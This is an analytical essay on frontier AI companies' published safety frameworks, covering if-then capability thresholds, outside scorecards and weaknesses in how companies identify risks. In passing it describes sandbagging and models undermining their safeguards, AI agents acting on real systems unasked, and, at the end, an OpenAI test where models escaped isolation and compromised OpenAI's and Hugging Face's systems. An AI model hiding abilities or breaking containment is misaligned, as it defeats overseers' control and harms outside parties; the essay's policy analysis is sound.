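# Gaps in frontier AI companies' safety frameworks, and how systematic risk identification could address them

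## What AI safety frameworks are and how risk management normally works

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. These "frontier" models are general-purpose systems that can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The risks include biological weapons built with a model's help, automated attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that act outside their developers' control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets out which dangers the company watches for, at what point it considers a model dangerous, and what it will do then.

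The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California and the European Union have since created legal duties around them. Outside reviewers have given them low scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most companies hardly commit to looking for unfamiliar risks, that the frameworks use words such as "severe" instead of measurable thresholds, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Aviation and nuclear power have worked on similar problems for decades, and their methods for finding risks before an accident are obvious ones to borrow. Whether they would help depends on what the frameworks do now and how risk management works in other industries.

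### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic published the first company policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) released a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework soon afterwards. Anthropic (2026) counts this spread as a success of its own policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top" among rivals. The timing fits, but METR had introduced the idea before any of the three companies published, so it is hard to divide the credit between METR and Anthropic.

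At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and assign roles and resources for keeping to them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold.

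Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) dates more than half of these frameworks to 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list, names six signatories with no framework: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR does not count IBM or Samsung among the twelve because IBM has only summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung's framework concerns AI that runs on its devices.

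Safety frameworks change quickly, so any statement about what one requires needs a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the fifth version that year.

### The if-then rule

The frameworks share an approach that Anthropic calls an "if-then" commitment. A company first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic scientific training produce a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must stop work on the model until safeguards of a stated strength are in place.

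Anthropic's first policy grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Level 3 required stricter protections than level 2, and Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. In May 2025 it activated level 3 for the relevant models, which meant, among other things, using software filters to screen users' requests and the models' answers for material useful in making chemical or biological weapons.

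Stelling and colleagues state the rule more exactly. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable stand-in for how much risk a model poses, such as a test score. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. If the KRI reaches *x*, the KCI must reach *y*, and if the company cannot get the KCI to *y*, it pauses. The hard part is choosing *y*, which must be high enough to keep the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) below the company's risk tolerance (the most risk it says it will accept). A complete rule therefore needs a stated tolerance and an argument connecting the two indicators to it.

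OpenAI has two thresholds, which stop work at different stages. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI faced the second case in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical in this domain if it can, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an autonomous agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. It did not halt Astra's development as a whole, and it did not list the activities it paused. The rule still led OpenAI to act before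 it had proof that Astra had reached the Critical level.

People can agree on an if-then rule without predicting when a danger will arrive. Someone who thinks models will never help anyone build a weapon can accept the same rule as someone who expects it next year. But the rule needs a test that gives a clear answer, and Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

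The rule also depends on a company being willing to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic wrote that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it commits to follow only where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI had loosened its own rule a year earlier, saying it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). At the end of 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR still found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve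 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

Even with a clear test and a company determined to act on it, a safety framework would still have a gap, because if-then rules cover only the dangers that someone thought to include.

### The stages of ordinary risk management

Outside AI, the usual reference for risk management is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), published by ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies. It gives guidance for any organisation and any type of risk, and ISO does not offer it for certification. It divides risk management into stages, which the table lists beside their closest matches in an AI safety framework.

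| Stage | What the organisation does | Closest match in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Decides what the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept | A list of risk domains, such as cyberattacks; seldom an explicit risk tolerance |
| Identification | Finds and describes what could go wrong, and why | Risk scenarios, which companies usually call threat models |
| Analysis | Works out how likely and how severe each risk is, given existing safeguards | Tests of dangerous abilities |
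| Evaluation | Compares the result with the criteria and decides whether to act | The judgement that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold |
| Treatment | Chooses safeguards, applies them and checks whether the residual risk is acceptable | Protection against theft of the model, limits on its use, or a halt |

Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping run alongside all five stages, and an organisation is supposed to go round the loop repeatedly.

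The first rows of the table match only loosely. Under ISO's process, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it measures anything. AI companies mostly start from the capability threshold and don't state what level of risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders therefore have to infer that level from how the company responds.

ISO 31000 has its own drawback for this purpose. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives, and a company can meet all of these while people outside it are harmed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) keeps ISO's stages but takes their content mainly from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that fits better because it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

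For example, a company might be about to release an assistant that writes fluently in many languages, converses naturally by voice and can act on the web. Criminals could use it for large-scale fraud by finding likely victims, winning their trust over weeks and talking them into sending money.

### What happens to a risk that nobody identifies

Suppose the company's staff never think of fraud, or assume it belongs to another department. Nobody writes a fraud scenario, so the analysts have nothing to estimate. Without an estimate, nobody can compare the risk with the company's risk tolerance or decide what to do about it. The engineers build no safeguard against fraud, the testers don't test for it, and after release the monitoring team tracks no indicators of it. ISO (2009), the previous edition of the standard, called comprehensive identification "critical" for this reason. The 2018 edition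 drops that sentence, but identification still comes before analysis, so a risk missed at identification is still left out of the later stages.

In the simplest case, a company estimates its total risk by multiplying each listed harm's likelihood by its severity and adding up the results. A harm missing from the list adds nothing to the total, as if its likelihood were zero. If fraud is missing, testing biological and cyber risks more carefully will make the total more precise, but the total will still leave out fraud. Someone who reads only the total can't tell whether it is low because the risk is low or because the list is incomplete.

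A risk missed during identification can still be caught later. A safeguard built for one danger sometimes catches another. For example, a system that flags accounts sending thousands of near-identical messages might catch fraudsters even if nobody designed it with fraud in mind. Testers looking for one problem sometimes find a different one. And because the process repeats, a risk missed in the first round can be added in the second. But all of these depend on luck or on somebody noticing harm after it has begun, and historically missed risks have mainly come to light through such harm.

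### Why AI companies cannot count on learning from accidents

Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied its failures. After a crash, they recover the wreckage and the flight recorders to look for the cause, and regulators can then order the same repair on every aircraft of that type. The type may stay in service for decades, so the lesson remains useful.

Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why this may not work for frontier AI:

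- Some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, such as an engineered pandemic, and leave no room for a second attempt.
- Abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist.
- A capable model might hide a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, or get around the restrictions placed on it.
- The expected rewards of advanced AI put companies under pressure to value speed over safety.

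These reasons are not equally strong. Aircraft makers also face commercial pressure, so AI differs at most in degree. The third reason is a sharper break with older engineering, because a cracked wing behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. Evidence for the second comes from Anthropic, which supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with biological work. It reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An accident investigation would have the same problem, because its findings would apply to a model that customers no longer use.

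The argument is strongest for a pandemic, where a single event could be catastrophic. It is weaker for fraud, which consists of many separate losses, most of them survivable for society, so a company could in principle learn from the early ones. But the company would first have to hear about them, which is difficult because the victims are scattered, they complain to their banks rather than the AI company, and many will never know that AI wrote the messages.

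### Four tests of a systematic search

If hindsight is unreliable, searching for risks beforehand matters more. ISO asks organisations to assess risk "systematically" but does not specify what counts as systematic. A search for risks is systematic, in a sense that an outsider can check, if it passes four tests, each of which has some basis in the two editions of ISO 31000.

1. It has a stated scope. The company writes down which models, uses, people and time period the search covers. "The assistant, as released to the public, including its voice and web functions" is a scope. "Our AI" is not.
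2. It follows a repeatable procedure. A second team with the same information and the same instructions should arrive at much the same list. A brainstorming session among senior staff can turn up excellent ideas and still fail, because its result depends on who was in the room.
3. It includes a check on coverage. Someone compares the finished list with something that the searchers did not write themselves, such as a catalogue of known AI harms, records of past incidents or the work of an independent team. No check can prove a list complete, but a check can show that it is incomplete.
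4. It records the reasons for exclusions. When the company sets a risk aside, it writes down why, and who decided.

The fourth test allows a company to leave a risk out of its framework but requires it to write down why. The company in the example might have good reasons to leave out fraud, since the losses fall short of catastrophe and banks and the police already deal with them. With those reasons on record, a colleague can reconsider the decision once the assistant can make phone calls on its own.

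## How outside reviewers have scored the frameworks

Outsiders can check a published framework line by line against a list of what a good one would contain. In the most detailed attempt, Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives letter grades to a partly different set of companies. A group convened at Oxford has compared five of the frameworks with international standards.

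### How SaferAI scored them

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, describes a good framework by combining established practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice at AI companies. Stelling and colleagues turned that description into 65 scoring criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion requires a company to state a risk tolerance for every risk domain, in words if not in numbers. A company could meet it by naming a number of deaths for biological weapons and a sum of money for cyberattacks.

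The team scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and published each of the 780 scores with the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured one with important gaps, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps, 90% for an excellent one and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

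Amazon, for example, averages 74% across the criteria for protecting a model against theft, because its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI scores 0%, as its framework mentions only "appropriate information security standards" and gives no detail.

One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a weaker check than two people scoring separately, since a reviewer who has seen the first score may be influenced by it. But the team published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, so readers can look up the basis for any score. The team also keeps its method fixed to track changes over time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered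 an earlier round, from July 2025, which also used 65 criteria.

### The scores

Anthropic scores highest overall (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median is 18%.

The criteria fall into four groups, which the study calls dimensions. Each counts for a quarter of the overall score.

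| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding risks and working out how they could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and the thresholds that follow from it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
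| Risk governance | Deciding who is responsible and who checks them | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic leads by one point because of its governance score. Without that dimension, OpenAI would be ahead, with an average of about 33% to Anthropic's 29%. Anthropic's overall lead therefore doesn't show that its framework is the best of the twelve at finding and measuring risks.

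Some of the widest gaps between companies are in risk treatment. Anthropic scores 100% for specifying how often it will repeat its tests, both in months and in the computing power used to improve the model, while seven companies score 10% or less on the same criterion. All twelve companies score 0% for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The weakest area, with a median of 6%, is what the study calls assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model would not cause harm even though it could. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do, which is understandable because researchers do not yet know how to give that kind of assurance.

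### What the peer ceiling means

The last column of the table scores a hypothetical framework. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved, then combined these scores using the usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median. (Earlier versions of the paper give 51% or 52%.) A company would get that score if it copied the best commitment on each criterion from its peers.

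A company can less easily dismiss a commitment as impractical when a competitor has already made it. The difference between the median and the ceiling varies by dimension. In governance it is 55 percentage points, and the study suggests this is because few AI companies have written board committees and internal auditors into their frameworks, though both have existed for decades. In risk analysis it is only 22 points because even the best companies do poorly, and the methods they lack may not exist yet.

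The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, though. Every score involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those where the scorers were generous. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five that the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can promise more because it may never have to act on the promise.

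SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The study discloses this in footnotes. G42 came third overall and has the highest score on several governance criteria, including 90% for having a management risk committee, where no other company scores above 25%. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally contain much of what SaferAI looks for, so these scores need not reflect biased scoring. But they are weaker evidence of what companies will commit to on their own initiative.

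### Limits of the SaferAI study

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published. For this study, the team read only the frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once, and partly because large companies publish more and would have had an advantage. As a result, the scores can be higher or lower than a company's practice warrants. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the team gave no credit for it because it could not tell whether Anthropic still does it. xAI got credit for its written commitments, even though it had committed in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them.

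The criteria also measure whether a commitment is present, but barely assess its quality. A company could earn points for defining a clear capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. The same goes for a company that promises outside audits but hires auditors who know little about AI.

Three of the six people who wrote the study, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also wrote the proposal that supplied the criteria. A low score can therefore mean that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. I think this matters more for the exact scores than for the broad findings, since many of the criteria match practices that experts widely supported in a 2023 survey.

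The scores are also going out of date. The highest score in the study went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause that version 2.2 contained. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026.

Two companies changed their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost points on some criteria. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would monitor after a model's release, including attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing, but replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Either company may still do these things internally, but outsiders can no longer hold it to them.

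### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, testing, harms that have already occurred, and openness. Institute staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot trace a grade to its reasons as closely as they can with a SaferAI score.

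Five companies appear in both assessments and have a framework of their own:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The other four companies in the Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a D- in that domain, partly because the experts gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI's method does not allow such credit.

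### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Google DeepMind averages 2.01 in the Index and Meta 1.32, on a scale where an A is worth 4. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, shows an even wider gap, with 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each assessment covers. In the Index, Google DeepMind gets a C+ for testing its models and Meta gets a D+. On current harms, which include performance on safety benchmarks and past incidents, they get a C and a D-. SaferAI doesn't score either area. When the Index's experts graded the frameworks alone, the two companies were one step apart, at C and C-.

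SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind are also close. Meta leads by six points on risk analysis and trails by seven on risk treatment, and its overall lead before rounding is less than one point. If treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would be ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's result to its more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index experts also praised Meta's threat modelling, but they found its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate and liked that Google DeepMind ties its security measures to an established scale. The two assessments therefore largely agree that the frameworks are similar in quality.

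The experts also considered how companies had changed their frameworks over time. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened theirs too. SaferAI scores each version of a framework on its own, so a company loses points for removing a promise but no extra points for breaking it.

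Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute organised its safety frameworks domain under SaferAI's headings and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own experts did only the grading, though they could still have reached different conclusions from SaferAI's.

### Comparing the frameworks with international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, without scoring them, with ISO 31000, its companion standard for AI, and safety standards that include one for medical devices. Three of the memo's 23 authors work at SaferAI, so it is not fully independent of SaferAI either, but its benchmark is the standards, not SaferAI's criteria.

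Several of the memo's criticisms match the low scores. Companies often don't say what they mean by risk, why they chose a particular threshold, or how a test result translates into a likelihood and severity of harm. The memo also points out that the standards require an organisation to give the people responsible for risk enough money and staff to do the job, and that most of the frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it.

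The comparison also found weaknesses in the standards. Some frameworks set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and its AI companion do not explicitly address. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluators to test models and try to defeat the safeguards, which risk management standards rarely include. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and an AI company may release many generations of models in that time. A company that followed the standards exactly would fill some of the gaps SaferAI found, but it could still lack capability thresholds, which the AI companies had to work out for themselves.

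### What a low score shows

A low score is good evidence that a company has made few public commitments specific enough for an outsider to check. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully the company behaves, and it does not measure how dangerous the company's models are. Cohere has the lowest score of the twelve, but that does not show that its models pose the greatest risk.

The percentages also don't show how far AI companies lag behind other industries. SaferAI has not scored an airline or a nuclear operator on the same 65 criteria, so it is unclear whether a well-run power station's published policy would get 90% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

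How much a low score matters depends on what the framework is for. If a company uses it mainly to organise its own learning, flexible wording is reasonable, because the staff will change their minds as they find out what works. If regulators and the public are supposed to rely on it, the same wording leaves them with little to enforce. California has moved towards the second use by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The fines encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones, which would lower their scores.

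## How companies choose which risks to track, and what they miss

Most AI companies with safety frameworks track the same few catastrophic risks: attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. They chose these risks by consulting experts, working out how models could contribute to disasters, and filtering the results. Risk identification has the lowest median score of the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so this section follows the process step by step to see where risks drop out.

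### How a risk gets onto the list

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how companies choose which risks to track. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The process centres on threat modelling, a practice from cybersecurity and national security in which analysts work out who might use a model to cause harm, and how.

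Analysts first do preliminary research and talk to experts to find dangers that deserve closer study. They can then start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a frontier model might help cause it. Or they can start from a model's capability and ask how people might misuse it or how it might lead to accidental harm. The Forum says good threat modelling usually combines the two approaches. Starting from the model seems more likely to reveal an unfamiliar harm, since anyone who starts from a catastrophe must already have thought of it.

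Researchers then investigate the most serious possibilities. They forecast when models will gain the relevant abilities, survey specialists, study the history of similar technologies, and hold workshops where AI researchers meet experts in fields such as biosecurity. They also run tabletop exercises, in which participants act out an imagined crisis. They aim to narrow a broad worry, such as chemical weapons, to a specific one, such as a model helping people with little skill make a known weapon. Finally, the company decides whether the risk belongs in its framework.

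Individual companies publish less about how they chose which risks to track. The Future of Life Institute compared five frameworks as they stood in November 2025. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Main risks in the framework | How the company explains the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons and AI that carries out AI research by itself, with cyberattacks under continuing study | Commissioned reports and discussions with specialists, forecasters and other companies |
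| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Internal research and outside advice, followed by five inclusion tests |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research by AI and, as an exploratory category, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) | "Early research", with no formal method |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | Defines catastrophic outcomes, maps what could cause them, and picks out scenarios that could be enough to produce them |
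| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control | No formal process |

Meta comes closest to a repeatable search because it describes a sequence of steps that another team could follow. Anthropic names the kinds of people it consulted but doesn't explain how their advice led to its two main priorities. Google DeepMind refers to "early research", which gives another team almost no information about how to repeat its search.

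The table describes late 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since then. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a risk could count as catastrophic under one framework and not the other.

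### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model adds to the danger already posed by existing tools such as search engines. The harm would be severe and large in scale. There is a credible path to that harm. Finally, the harm would be so fast or so hard to reverse that the company might not have time to react.

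Companies are this selective because a framework can require them to withhold a model or stop developing it. A company that committed to such drastic steps for every possible harm would either never release anything or stop taking its own rules seriously. Nuclear power, finance and national security also separate ordinary risks from the few that need exceptional precautions. Frontier models have so many uses that a complete list of possible harms would be enormous. The Forum notes that many developers have other policies for less extreme risks. It also says that governments broadly agree about the dangers of, for example, chemical weapons, while views on other AI harms vary more between cultures.

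This is a good argument for a short list of risks that can stop a release, but a company can still search widely before deciding what goes on the list. Someone has to estimate three of the Forum's four features (added danger, severity and speed), and estimation normally comes after identification. If a company uses these features to choose which risks to look at, it is judging the size of a risk before anyone has studied it. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that new safety practices at AI companies often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

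The Forum's point about other policies is also hard to check from outside. The company with the fraud-capable assistant may have an excellent anti-fraud team, so that leaving fraud out of the framework does little harm. The omission could be serious if each department assumes the other is dealing with fraud, but the framework would look the same in both cases.

### What the inclusion tests shut out

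OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Stelling and colleagues report that Meta uses the same tests, but the Future of Life Institute lists only four for Meta, omitting "measurable". Those four closely match the Forum's features. Each test is reasonable alone, but a risk that fails any one of them is not tracked.

A plausible risk must have a causal path from something the model can do to a severe harm. This requirement excludes pure speculation, but it also favours dangers with a history. Analysts can trace the route to a biological weapon by studying people who have tried to build one, which they can't do for a kind of accident that has never happened. The Forum accepts that an unlikely risk can still be credible and warns developers against becoming "overly speculative", but it gives no rule for distinguishing unlikely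 but credible risks from overly speculative ones.

The result of the severity test depends heavily on the threshold a company chooses. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Forum puts the economic figure at tens of billions, so a disaster costing $50 billion would be severe by its standard but too small by OpenAI's. The result also depends on how analysts group losses, since a million separate scams look minor individually but catastrophic in total.

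A net new harm is one that people could not cause with existing tools. Without this test, companies would spend their effort on information that anyone can find in a library. But existing tools include last year's AI models. Unless a company compares each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, each may appear to add only a little danger, and the total increase may never count as new.

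OpenAI's last test excludes harms that develop slowly and can be repaired. These are less urgent because society has time to notice and respond. A slow harm still qualifies for tracking if it is irremediable, but that is difficult to know in advance because some slow changes become hard to reverse only after people and institutions have come to depend on them.

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion differs from the others because it depends more on the state of research than on the danger itself. A risk meets it if researchers can build a test that tracks the relevant ability. OpenAI has a practical reason for requiring this, since an if-then rule needs a measurement to trigger it, and a company can't reliably keep a promise to act on a risk it can't test for. But a grave risk can fail the criterion simply because nobody has built the test yet. It may then stay excluded, because staff have less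 reason to develop a test for something their company doesn't track.

Anthropic used similar reasoning about highly persuasive AI. After consulting experts, it decided that this ability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Google DeepMind had access to much the same science but included harmful manipulation in its framework, so each company's choice evidently depended on more than the state of the research.

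OpenAI reduces the problem by keeping a second list, called "research categories", for risks that are still being studied. These include nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. Listing these risks is better than omitting them, though they influence the company's decisions less than the risks on its tracked list.

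The tests leave much to the judgement of the people applying them. OpenAI and Meta use nearly the same tests but reach opposite answers on large-scale fraud, and neither explains the difference. Such fraud is plausible and could be severe, but on a strict reading it fails the last test because it builds up through many separate losses, which banks can sometimes refund. OpenAI has no tracked category for it. The version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored lists widespread economic damage from "scaled long-form fraud and scams" among the catastrophic outcomes Meta says it must prevent.

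### Exclusions without reasons

Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study track between two and four risk domains. Only Google DeepMind covers all four that the study looks for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research by AI. OpenAI still scores higher on this criterion, with 63% to Google DeepMind's 43%, partly because it divides autonomy into more specific dangers, such as sandbagging and a model undermining the safeguards around it.

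Companies are worse at explaining why they left risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for documenting their reasons. Even OpenAI and Meta, which publish their criteria for including risks, don't say which criterion each excluded risk failed to meet. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI leaves out fraud because the losses are too small, too slow or too familiar, or what would have to change for OpenAI to reconsider.

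Cohere is unusually direct in excluding nuclear and radiological risks, as well as the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. It says studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear threat models or developed ways to measure the risks. Stelling and colleagues still score Cohere's reasons at no more than 10%, which seems harsh when most companies give no reasons.

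Cohere's reason for setting the risk aside is weaker than it looks, because immature studies only leave the size of a risk uncertain. Its case would be stronger if tests had shown that its own models couldn't act independently for long. There is also newer evidence from 2026, when several organisations reported AI agents acting on real computer systems in ways nobody had asked for. Those agents ran on other companies' models, so the incidents don't show that Cohere's would do the same, but they make it harder to dismiss the subject as theoretical. Because Cohere stated its reason, readers can see that it needs to be reconsidered, which they can't do for companies that gave no reason.

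### Looking for risks that nobody has named

All twelve companies score 10% or less for committing to look for new risk domains before releasing a model, and nine score zero. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the companies describes a process designed to find types of risk that aren't already on its list.

The Future of Life Institute's account is slightly more favourable. It notes that Google DeepMind promises to "continue to assess" whether severe risks may arise in other domains, and that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new assessments if it finds any. Google DeepMind gives no method for keeping its promise, so a score near zero is fair. Meta's workshops are at least the beginning of a process and arguably deserve more credit than SaferAI gives them.

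The institute also mentions red teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can produce surprises, but testers told to defeat a filter for weapons information will mostly find new ways around that filter. Some testers need to work without a target to find new categories of harm. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming research took this approach, but companies have generally not committed to such methods.

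OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in its 2023 framework, promising a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk. It described its existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the later version, though OpenAI may still do the work privately.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use their released models or by consulting experts in fields outside the current list. Developers can consult experts at any time, but they can study this use only after release. The Forum itself says that frameworks exist for harms that arrive quickly and without adequate warning, and monitoring use may reveal such a harm only once the damage has begun.

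Findings also have to reach the people who maintain the list of risks. All twelve companies score 10% or less for committing to use red-teaming results to update their risk models, and only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release and adding what it finds. Other companies describe a few promising practices. Nvidia interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs, and xAI says it may survey employees about developments they expect. SaferAI counts these under risk culture, but they could also help companies find new risks, because engineers are often the first to see a model do something strange.

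### Incidents that began inside the organisations

In 2026, OpenAI had a serious incident during internal cybersecurity tests, before any release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models broke through controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and also the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

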